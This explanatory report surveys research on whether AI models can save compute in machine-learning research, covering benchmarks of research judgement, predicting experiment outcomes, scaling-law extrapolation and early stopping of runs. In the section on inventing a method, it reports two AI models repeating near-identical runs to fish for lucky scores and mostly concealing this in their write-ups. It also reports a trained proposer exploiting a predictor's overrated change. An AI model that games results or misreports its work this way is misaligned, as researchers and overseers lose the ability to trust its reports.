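The benchmark separates judgement from programming skill by dividing the work between two AI agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words and never writes or runs the code. The Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the description and reports the numbers. It may not suggest what to try next, and it sends the experiment back if the description leaves out something important. Each attempt gets one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, and runs one experiment at a time. The attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

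Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a demanding standard, because a model's score is its average over six attempts per task.

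Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier by taking the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores and finding when the better attempt first reached it. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with a lower score after 40 hours, and the expert reached that score after ten, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They then take the geometric mean over attempts and over tasks, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another cancel out.

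This method can't distinguish between models that are all much weaker than the experts, or measure how far a strong model surpasses the experts. The paper therefore compares old models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then converts the ratios into expert units using models that can be measured on both scales.

### Much less compute, slightly better results

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of them. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately naive solution, and 1 matches the experts' best solution.

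| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best human experts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 (0.27–0.95) | 0.75 | 46 |
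| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' GPU time to reach the same score, and its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The interval for its multiplier is wide because there are only eight tasks and their multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also did better than the experts on average, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better.

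The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The final scores show no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Diminishing returns probably explain much of this difference. Each improvement in a project takes longer to find than the last, so a slightly better researcher can reach an old record much sooner without getting much further by the end. For example, if each doubling of compute added about 0.12 to the final score, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient as the experts would finish only 0.14 ahead of them, which was Opus 5.5's actual lead. The multiplier therefore measures how quickly a model gets to a result that experts could also reach, and is only weak evidence about whether it can reach results they couldn't.

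The tasks are also easier to work on than much of a laboratory's research, because everything fits on one GPU and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. To see how much the scoring helps, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that the models had to build their own measures of progress. The two tested models' multipliers roughly halved, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and no experts tried the harder version, so their performance might have fallen as much.

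### Which saving the multiplier measures

TasteVal's budget allows only one experiment to run at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that a multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware.

In the formula for project time, each TasteVal experiment is its own round, and the time spent running experiments is their total GPU time. Needing fewer runs, shorter runs or fewer rounds would each reduce this total, so the same multiplier could come from any of the three. The difference matters a lot in a laboratory. In the earlier project with 600 runs, 30 rounds and 2,500 GPUs, a researcher who needed 2.3 times fewer runs and 2.3 times fewer rounds would finish in about 157 hours instead of 360, while one who needed fewer runs in each round but still needed 30 rounds would take 360 hours.

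The multiplier also leaves out thinking time, because the main budget counts only time when the GPU is in use. A typical model attempt took 48 hours in total, while the typical expert worked for 67 hours.

The paper gives some evidence about where the savings came from, but doesn't separate the sources. Opus 5.5 proposed half as many experiments as the best experts, but that doesn't mean half as many runs, because experts usually tested one change per experiment, while models such as Fable 5.1 packed several training runs into one. Everyone was supposed to use the full 40 hours, so the counts cover the whole attempt, not just the part needed to match a given score. Excluding rejected proposals, an Opus 5.5 experiment used about 1.7 GPU-hours and an expert's about 0.9. o1 proposed about as few experiments as Opus 5.5 but had a multiplier 30 times lower, so a low count alone doesn't show good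 judgement.

In another comparison, Opus 4.8 worked without a separate Coder. It carried out about three times as many training runs as it had with the Coder, using the same 40 hours, so its average run must have been much shorter. Its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it had with the Coder, so fewer long runs and more short runs seem to have been about equally good.

The models' habits suggest that they could save more runs. In their first experiment, the strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, and they later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. It also rarely shortened runs by cancelling experiments when the idea looked bad. Models have become better at using the end of the budget, though. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

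### Predicting the results of single experiments

Directing a whole project takes many skills, so Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction alone. They took 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal attempts and asked models to predict each score from the description and the results of earlier experiments. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, measured relative to how much scores usually changed between experiments. Even a perfect forecaster would have had an error of at least 0.21, because identical training runs give slightly different results. The best models' errors were about halfway between the two. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

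Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) studied the question with new experiments in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They started with ordinary solutions to eight past contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, with problems such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to these solutions. The researchers asked for half of the changes to make the result worse, so that there would be both failures and successes to predict. Five models then read the task, the code and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The researchers excluded failed runs and missing predictions, which left 269 changes.

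The best model, Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes and had an R² of 0.49. (R², the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual changes, is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.) The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% and had an R² of 0.13. Results varied widely from task to task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another, so an overall average is a poor guide to how much a lab could trust predictions on a new problem.

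All five models appeared to underestimate large changes, but some underestimation is expected because a forecaster who is unsure should make cautious predictions. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same R² would have predicted about 1.0. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averages about 0.8, so its predictions are slightly too large.

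### How many runs a prediction saves

Bansal and colleagues also calculate how much a given R² helps a researcher who can run only one of many ideas. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the top-ranked idea's improvement over the average idea is, on average, √R² times the best idea's improvement. Opus 5.5 has an R² of 0.49, so its top-ranked idea would achieve 70% of the best idea's improvement on average.

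We can extend this calculation to find how many runs the ranking saves. Suppose a researcher has 16 ideas, runs some of them, and keeps the best. The table shows the average gain as a share of what running all 16 would give, and how many randomly chosen ideas the researcher would have to run to match it.

| Predictions | Run only the top-ranked idea | Run the top three |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0%, same as 1 random run | 48%, same as 3 random runs |
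| Kimi K3 (R² = 0.13) | 36%, same as about 2 | 73%, same as about 6 |
| Opus 5.5 (R² = 0.49) | 70%, same as 5 or 6 | 91%, same as 11 or 12 |

With Opus 5.5's predictions, three runs achieve as much as 11 or 12 without them, an almost fourfold reduction in runs. Mediocre predictions can be this useful because they only need to rank a few good ideas near the top, not identify the best one.

This estimate is optimistic for several reasons. Real projects contain few ideas designed to fail, so the candidates are more alike and probably harder to rank than those in the study. The calculation also assumes that each run measures an idea's value exactly. If most of a field's progress comes from rare ideas with enormous gains, missing one loses much more progress than a normal distribution implies. The estimate also uses picking at random as its baseline, which no competent researcher does. Bansal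 and colleagues didn't ask human experts for predictions, so the saving compared with an expert could be much smaller than fourfold.

### Learning from earlier experiments

The models in that study had no records of past experiments on the task, whereas a laboratory has thousands. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such records help. They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, which covered training language models from scratch, improving trained models, and making models run faster. Producing the records took 171,862 H100-hours, or about 65 per record. A language model, usually Claude Opus 5, then read a set of records and predicted the results of new experiments.

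Records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77 across five settings. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the ideas matches their actual order. In a separate comparison of five settings that all involved training language models from scratch, records from other settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

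To see what would happen if a laboratory ran only the most promising ideas, Wang and colleagues divided the new experiments into groups of 16 and had the predictor pick three from each. The table shows how much worse the best of the three was, on average, than the best of all 16. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Setting | Unit | Random choice | Predictor without records | Predictor with records |
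|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small OLMo3 language model | bits per byte | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 |
| Diffusion language model | bits per byte | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 |
| Training a model on mathematics | percentage points | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Training a model on coding | percentage points | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 |
| Speeding up a model | tokens per second | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 |

In the coding setting, a laboratory that skipped 13 of every 16 runs would lose an average of 0.83 percentage points per group by wrongly rejecting good ideas if it had the records, and 2.20 without them. In the task of speeding up a model, a simple statistical method that looked up similar past experiments did better than the language model, with an average loss of 1.62 from such rejections.

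Looking up similar experiments can mislead badly when the records come from a different project. This simple method predicted that a variant of Muon, an optimiser that updates a model's parameters, would help a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036 bits per byte. The language model, even without records, predicted that the result would be worse by 0.035.

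A longer test had eight rounds. Each round added 16 new ideas, and the predictor chose three to run from all those still available, for a total of 24 out of 128. When it started with 244 records from the same setting, its final gain was 15.8% larger than with no records. With 244 records from other settings, the gain was 11.6% larger. The test compared gains after the same number of runs, so it doesn't directly show how many fewer runs the predictor would need to reach the same gain if it had the records.

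### When predictions replace runs

These tests use predictions to choose which experiments to run. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and let an AI agent act on some predictions without running the experiment. They trained a fairly small language model (4 billion parameters) on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for Kaggle-style tasks, along with what each program printed. Given a new program, the model, also called MLE-World, predicts its error messages, training log and score.

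MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger, general-purpose models tested. Its predicted score was within 5% of the true score 78.1% of the time, but always guessing a typical score for the task would have been that close 55.2% of the time. Many of its accurate score predictions therefore reflect what is typical for the task rather than an assessment of the specific idea being tested.

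The predictions improved the search for better programs. In each step, an agent wrote or revised four candidates, used MLE-World to choose one or combine them, and ran only the result. Ko and colleagues tested five versions of this method on 17 tasks, with three 12-hour attempts per task. The agent's entries placed on average at the 45th percentile of the human competitors' leaderboard without predictions, and between the 47th and 52nd with them, depending on the version. The best version gained 6.7 points, with a standard error of 2.5, but some of the smaller gains could be chance.

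The agent could then skip a run if MLE-World's confidence about the result was high enough, but it always ran programs that seemed likely to set a new record. Skipping cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40%, with no clear loss in quality. One method averaged the 55th percentile with 5.7 hours of real runs per attempt, compared with 9.9 hours for the original agent.

Some of this saving would not carry over to a good research team. More than half of the programs in the training data crashed, and another 7% ran out of time or were interrupted. Predicting that a program will crash saves a run, but it takes less research taste than predicting that a working idea won't help.

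One experiment shows how relying on a predictor can rule out good ideas. When the agent always chose the candidate with the best predicted score while improving a program, its entries averaged the 39th percentile. The average rose to the 45th when the agent gave a bonus to candidates for which MLE-World's predictions were less certain. The bonus lets the agent try good ideas that the predictor underrates, but it also leads to some runs that turn out badly.

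MLE-World needed about half a million earlier runs, so it saves compute overall only if it guides a great many later experiments. It also did worse on three tasks it hadn't seen in training, where 53.3% of its predictions matched the real output.

### Inventing a method

All this evidence concerns choosing among fairly ordinary changes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the research group Epoch AI gave two AI models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

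GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO did, apparently by copying techniques the model already had access to. But the method made training much slower, so at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also used their runs badly. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups mostly concealed this. In its notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Identical runs are useful for measuring noise, but the models used them to pick out lucky scores. This increases the number of experiments a researcher runs and means that people also need to check the results.

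Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 had very likely read about SDPO, but it gave up on reproducing the method after several bad results, even though the method works. A test run can therefore lead a researcher to reject a good idea if the researcher implements it incorrectly or doesn't know when a failure is worth investigating.

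This result is strong evidence against the claim that those models could replace researchers, but weaker evidence against the savings in the other studies. SDPO is a single method and a published success, so the models were competing with an idea that had already beaten many others. We don't know how often a human expert would match it with the same code and 3,000 GPU-hours. The result fits TasteVal's figures quite well, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a compute multiplier of only 0.59 there. The models that beat TasteVal's experts are newer, and some of them could not be tested fairly here because they already knew the answer.

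A laboratory could also save many runs without an AI that invents anything, since AI models can already save compute on tasks like those in TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final solutions to those tasks by originality. Most used a known recipe or combined known parts, some changed a part substantially, and none contained a new part. The human experts' solutions were similar, with 20% known recipes, 72% combinations and 8% modifications.

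If the largest advances come from new methods, though, these savings don't apply to the most important part of research. *TasteVal* gives the models a problem and a score, but an open-ended project starts with neither. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly argues that benchmarks cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to check, while research can be much messier. Prime Intellect also found nothing fundamentally new in its NanoGPT race, even though the models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments.

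### Whether taste goes stale without experiments

Another objection is that researchers get their taste from experiments. They see what works, directly or through colleagues, and develop a sense of what will work next. That sense goes out of date because people forget and because lessons from last year's models may not apply to this year's. A laboratory that ran fewer experiments would therefore save compute now but have worse judgement later. Adding researchers wouldn't help much, since they would all be learning from the same few results.

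Thinking harder is a limited substitute for running experiments. One way to do it is to generate more ideas and pick the best, but this has diminishing returns even with a perfect judge. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. Wang and colleagues found that raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting improved its rank correlation on one task from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas giving it records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. In *TasteVal*, forcing Opus 5.0 to think much longer between experiments made it use compute about 1.4 times as efficiently but cost 53% more, and the interval for the efficiency gain (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

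Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, provide direct evidence that judgement can become outdated. They trained an AI model to propose improvements to language models, and rewarded it according to the gains that a second model predicted. The second model learned from 100 records of real experiments. When it compared two proposals, it initially picked the better one 72% of the time. This fell to 37%, worse than chance, as training changed what the first model proposed.

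For example, the predictor was too optimistic about a change to Nanochat's optimiser that made the model much worse. Proposals with this change still earned high rewards, so the share of proposals that included it rose from 30% to 79%.

The decline was probably faster than it would be in ordinary research, because the training selected for proposals that the predictor overrated. Research fields also change for other reasons. Still, any laboratory that picks ideas by their predicted gain will tend to choose ones that the predictor overrates.

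The best reply to the objection comes from another version of the same experiment, in which Lin and colleagues stopped training at intervals, actually ran some of the highest-rated proposals, and gave the results to the predictor. The predictor's accuracy never fell below 61%, and the whole of training used 136 new runs. In the later part of the main experiment, 69 new runs were enough to guide the scoring of more than 14,000 proposals, or about one run for every 200. After the first set of new results, the share of proposals with the bad change to Nanochat fell to 8%.

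So taste depends on experiments, but it may not need many. An AI system can also learn from every run its laboratory has recorded, including unpublished failures. Some of this knowledge carries over to new settings. Lin and colleagues trained a version of their proposer on data that excluded experiments on the Qwen3 family of models, and its proposals for Qwen3 still produced more than twice the average gain of those from GPT-6 Sol, a more general model. AI models may also be getting better at learning from fewer examples. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* found that three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten games of the same board game, although research is much less repetitive.

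The choice of new runs matters as well as their number. With the same total budget of 200 real runs, Lin and colleagues found that the final proposals gained about a third less when they ran randomly chosen proposals instead of the ones the predictor rated highest. A laboratory that wants to skip most of its experiments therefore has to keep testing the ideas it is most confident in, because those are the ones it would be most tempted to accept without a run.

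## Tests of how far a run can be shrunk

Even a laboratory that predicts results well has to run some experiments, but it can try to use less compute on each one. Researchers can train a smaller model and extrapolate to the size they care about, train for less time, or start a full-length run and stop it once the outcome is clear. Each method substitutes a different measurement for the one they want, which is safe only if both would lead to the same decision.

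### Fitting a curve to small runs

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. It usually falls smoothly as training uses more compute, along a curve called a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute of the run, and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. A and α determine how far above E the curve starts and how fast it falls. To find E, A and α, researchers train models of increasing size, record each one's final loss, and fit the curve to the results. They can then use the curve to estimate the loss of a run that is too expensive to try.

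*Universal scaling law* (2026) quotes a curve that Microsoft AI fitted for its own models, with E = 0.696 and α = 0.177. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above 0.696. The paper's forecast for MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, came within 0.3% of the final loss. The forecast extrapolated about 130-fold in compute from smaller models and also used three early measurements from the large run itself. At 10^24 operations on Microsoft's curve, a 0.3% difference in loss is equivalent to a difference of about 8% in compute. A forecast this accurate could detect a change that saves a third of the compute, but could not reliably detect one that saves 5%.

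Delphi is an open series of language models of increasing size. Its developers recorded a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it. The forecast was accurate to within 0.2% and used 300 times less compute than the run itself, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the loss of seven larger Delphi runs from the same 81 small ones. The average error was 0.149 nats (the unit of loss) for an ordinary fitted curve, 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast, and 0.009 for a method that corrected the ordinary curve using each run's settings. Better analysis therefore reduced the error by a factor of 16 without additional runs.

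A curve can forecast one run correctly and still be uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted four published ladders in the usual way, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the usual search often misses the best fit, which better software can correct. But on artificial data, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

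### When the curves cross

To choose between two methods, a researcher can fit a curve to each. Suppose E is 2 for both. With method A, the loss above 2 starts at 1.0 for the smallest run and shrinks by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. With method B, it starts at 1.2 but shrinks by 25%.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.200 |
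| 10 | 2.800 | 2.900 |
| 100 | 2.640 | 2.675 |
| 1,000 | 2.512 | 2.506 |
| 10,000 | 2.410 | 2.380 |

Method A performs better at the three smallest sizes, but the curves cross at about 670 times the compute of the smallest run. At the largest size, method A would need 2.2 times as much compute to match method B. A researcher would therefore choose the wrong method by picking the winner of the small runs, but could find the right one by fitting curves to the first three rows. Those six runs use about 1% as much compute as two runs at the largest size.

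But this only works if the measurements are nearly exact. If method B's loss in the third row were 2.690 instead of 2.675, the curve through its three points would level off at 2.2 and predict 2.440 for the largest run. Method A would then seem better at every size because of an error of about half a percent in one run.

Real methods can also change rank as compute grows. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Some methods that looked better with little compute were worse with a lot, because they improved quickly but levelled off at lower performance. The team could often predict this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their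 longest run closely predicted the result at 100,000. That is only a twofold extrapolation, so it is much weaker evidence for shrinking runs than the Delphi forecast.

Other advantages shrink as models grow, but don't reverse. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the best new optimisers trained a model with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as efficiently as AdamW, the standard choice. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as efficient. A laboratory that tested only the small model would expect to save 29% of its training compute, but would save about 9% on the larger one and perhaps nothing at the size of a modern frontier model.

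### How often small runs pick the right winner

The most direct test is to run the same comparison at a small size and a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 training datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

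Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these runs takes roughly a fortieth of the compute of a run with 1 billion parameters, so testing all 25 datasets at the small size takes less compute than one run at the large size.

The harm from the other 20% depends on which pairs a laboratory gets wrong, and misranking two nearly equal datasets does little harm. If the results follow a normal distribution, 80% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. The dataset that does best at the small size would then give, on average, 81% of the best dataset's improvement. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the figure for Opus 5.5's predictions, made without any runs, was somewhat lower at 70%, although the two studies tested very different changes.

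Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results at several small sizes. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't anticipate a crossing. The curves did seem to cross often, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise. A fitted curve also adds its own errors, as in the example with methods A and B. These results cover a fairly small step in size, and rankings at one size might do much worse across a thousandfold increase in compute.

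The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. Small models could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the large runs used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of the large runs themselves helped predict the winner.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found similar variety when they reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study. On only 18 (39%) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as the models' loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data seemed better. These are failures to forecast scores, and a small run can still pick the better of two options without predicting either score accurately.

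### More runs, but smaller ones

Some disagreements between small and large runs come from poor tuning. Developers must choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, before training, and the best values for a small model may not suit a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) showed how to set up networks of different widths so that nearly the same hyperparameters work for all of them. A team could then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Such methods are now fairly routine, and recent work studies the harder question of whether a comparison between two designs also carries over from small models to large ones.

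Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that runs can often be shrunk, but only if researchers tune the small models much more thoroughly than usual. They trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they couldn't see a reliable scaling curve. With 64 combinations the curve was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

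So shrinking the runs can increase the number a project needs, but it still saves a lot of compute. A run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million, so even 256 of the small runs use only 1/256 of the compute of one large run. The small runs can also be done in parallel, and each takes less than an hour on one GPU.

As a test, Lourie, Cho and colleagues revisited the question of where a transformer, the standard design for language models, should have its normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on placing them before each main block instead of after it. The team reached the same answer with experiments that used about as much compute as a handful of runs with 1 billion parameters. But the curves alone did not settle the question, because the later placement eventually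 won if each design had its own E, while the earlier one stayed ahead if both shared one E. The team chose the earlier placement partly because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had tested. This is a weaker test than a forecast about an open question, because the team knew the right answer in advance.

Poor tuning can also make a useless idea look good. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate made a widely used baseline up to twice as fast, so many optimisers that seemed twice as fast as AdamW had probably beaten a badly tuned version of it.

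Small runs can misjudge which training data is better because each dataset may need its own learning rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of the same dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which version gave better results. Tuning the small model separately for every dataset would take many runs, so they tried a learning rate about 30 times lower than usual. At that rate, the result depends mostly on how well the data's updates point toward a better model, and less on how training copes with large steps. Across 23 datasets, the small model's ranking then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models with 1 billion parameters. This saves compute per run without adding runs, although the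 small models learn very little.

### Training for less time

Shortening a run while keeping the model at full size avoids extrapolating from one model size to another, but the method that does best in a short run may not be the best for a long one. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimiser for shorter training, but Kron and Soap overtook it when the models trained on at least eight times the standard amount of data for their size.

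Stopping long runs early can also rank methods wrongly. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which brings a rapid improvement, and some methods gain more from this than others. In the optimiser study, the loss curves of two methods sometimes crossed several times during this phase. It is therefore safer to compare short runs that each have their own complete schedule than long runs stopped halfway.

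The risk that unfinished runs give the wrong ranking depends on what the researcher is comparing. *DataDecide* found that unfinished runs predicted the better dataset as reliably as finished runs of smaller models that used the same compute. All those runs used the same training recipe, so lowering the learning rate probably helped most datasets by similar amounts. The choice of optimiser affects how the model responds to the learning rate, so there is less reason to expect a ranking of optimisers to hold.

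### Stopping runs in stages

Successive halving starts many runs, gives each a little time, and continues only the most promising ones. The name comes from the simplest version, which discards half the runs at each stage, but researchers can keep any fixed share. Suppose a team has 64 settings to test, a full run takes 64 hours, and the team keeps a quarter of the runs at each stage.

| Stage | Runs | Each run continues until | Additional run-hours |
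|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | hour 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | hour 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | hour 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 1 | hour 64 | 48 |

This takes 208 run-hours instead of 4,096, or 95% less. But it adds three decision points where the team needs results before it can continue. If the team can run all 64 at once, the winner still finishes after 64 hours, the same as if no runs had been stopped early. If it can run only 16 at once, the procedure takes 67 hours instead of 256, and most of the machines are free for other projects during the last two stages.

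If some runs are slower than others, machines may also sit idle until the stage finishes. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) introduced a version that avoids this by promoting a run as soon as enough others have reached the same stage for a comparison. But *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) points out that this version promotes some runs it would have rejected if it had waited for all the results.

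This procedure resembles successive halving, the coin-tossing method that discards the worse half of the coins after each round. A coin's early tosses are unbiased evidence about its later ones, but a training run that starts slowly may finish best. Successive halving would stop such a run at the first stage, even if the team repeated it with different random seeds. The team therefore needs to forecast each run's final result instead of only comparing current results.

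### Forecasting a run from its beginning

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on a benchmark of 682 real training runs called Tea Leaves. A forecaster gets the first 20% of a run and predicts the curve at eight later points. Language models also get the run's settings, a description and parts of its code, whereas curve fitters get only the numbers so far. A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no better than assuming the last value will never change. A score of 0.70 means the error is typically 30% of the error from that assumption.

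| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs by the wider community | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth pretraining curves, language models add little to a good curve fitter. They help more with reinforcement learning, where rewards fluctuate and the description contains information that the early curve doesn't show. The community runs were hard to predict with any method, largely because their owners had recorded few measurements. Past experiments helped, as they did with predictions made before training. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error by 39%.

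Zhao and colleagues replayed ten pretraining sweeps (sets of runs that differ in a few settings) to see how much compute the forecasts could save. They observed every run for 20% of its length, then continued only the one that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, the chosen run's final loss was higher than the best run's by less than 1% of the range between the best and worst runs in the sweep.

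A simpler rule is to continue whichever runs were ahead at that point. To do as well as the forecasts, it had to keep a quarter of the runs in one group of sweeps and half in the other. Forecasting used 33.5% less training budget than this rule in the first group and 42.6% less in the second, and about two thirds less than finishing every run. For example, in a sweep of eight runs, training all of them to 20% of their full length and then finishing one takes 30% of the full budget, while finishing two takes 40% and finishing four takes 60%.

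For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, choosing runs by forecast worked no better than the simple rule, even though language models had their largest lead in forecasting skill in reinforcement learning. Good forecasts of each curve can still put the runs in the wrong order, because the differences between runs may be smaller than the forecast errors.

Forecasters were also poor at detecting runs that would fail completely. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. At a point 2% of the training budget before a failure, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. When systems could raise false alarms on one in five healthy runs, the best caught only 41% of failures, excluding one system that relied on a measurement used to define many of the failures. A laboratory can therefore save compute more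 easily on runs that will be mediocre than on runs that will collapse.

### What better judgement can relax

Three obstacles keep runs from shrinking further, and skill helps more with some than with others. The most familiar is noise. In one sweep by Zhao and colleagues, runs that differed only in random seed had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.006 nats. A researcher needs about eight runs of each of two methods to detect a difference of that size between them with reasonable confidence.

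A better researcher can choose measurements with less noise or a wider spread between methods. *Signal and Noise* (2025) analyses 465 models on 30 benchmarks and finds that averaging several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) makes small models better at predicting large ones. In *DataDecide*, replacing accuracy with the probability a model assigns to the correct answer raised agreement on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. But some randomness remains between identical training runs, and only more runs can average it out.

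Small models may also lack the ability being tested. If every small model scores zero on a mathematics test, there is no trend to extrapolate. Sometimes a finer measurement solves this. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* notes that in the Delphi suite, scores on hard tests stay near chance below about 10^21 operations, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. But on the two mathematics benchmarks in *DataDecide*, small models could hardly predict which dataset would give the higher accuracy, whichever measure Magnusson and colleagues used.

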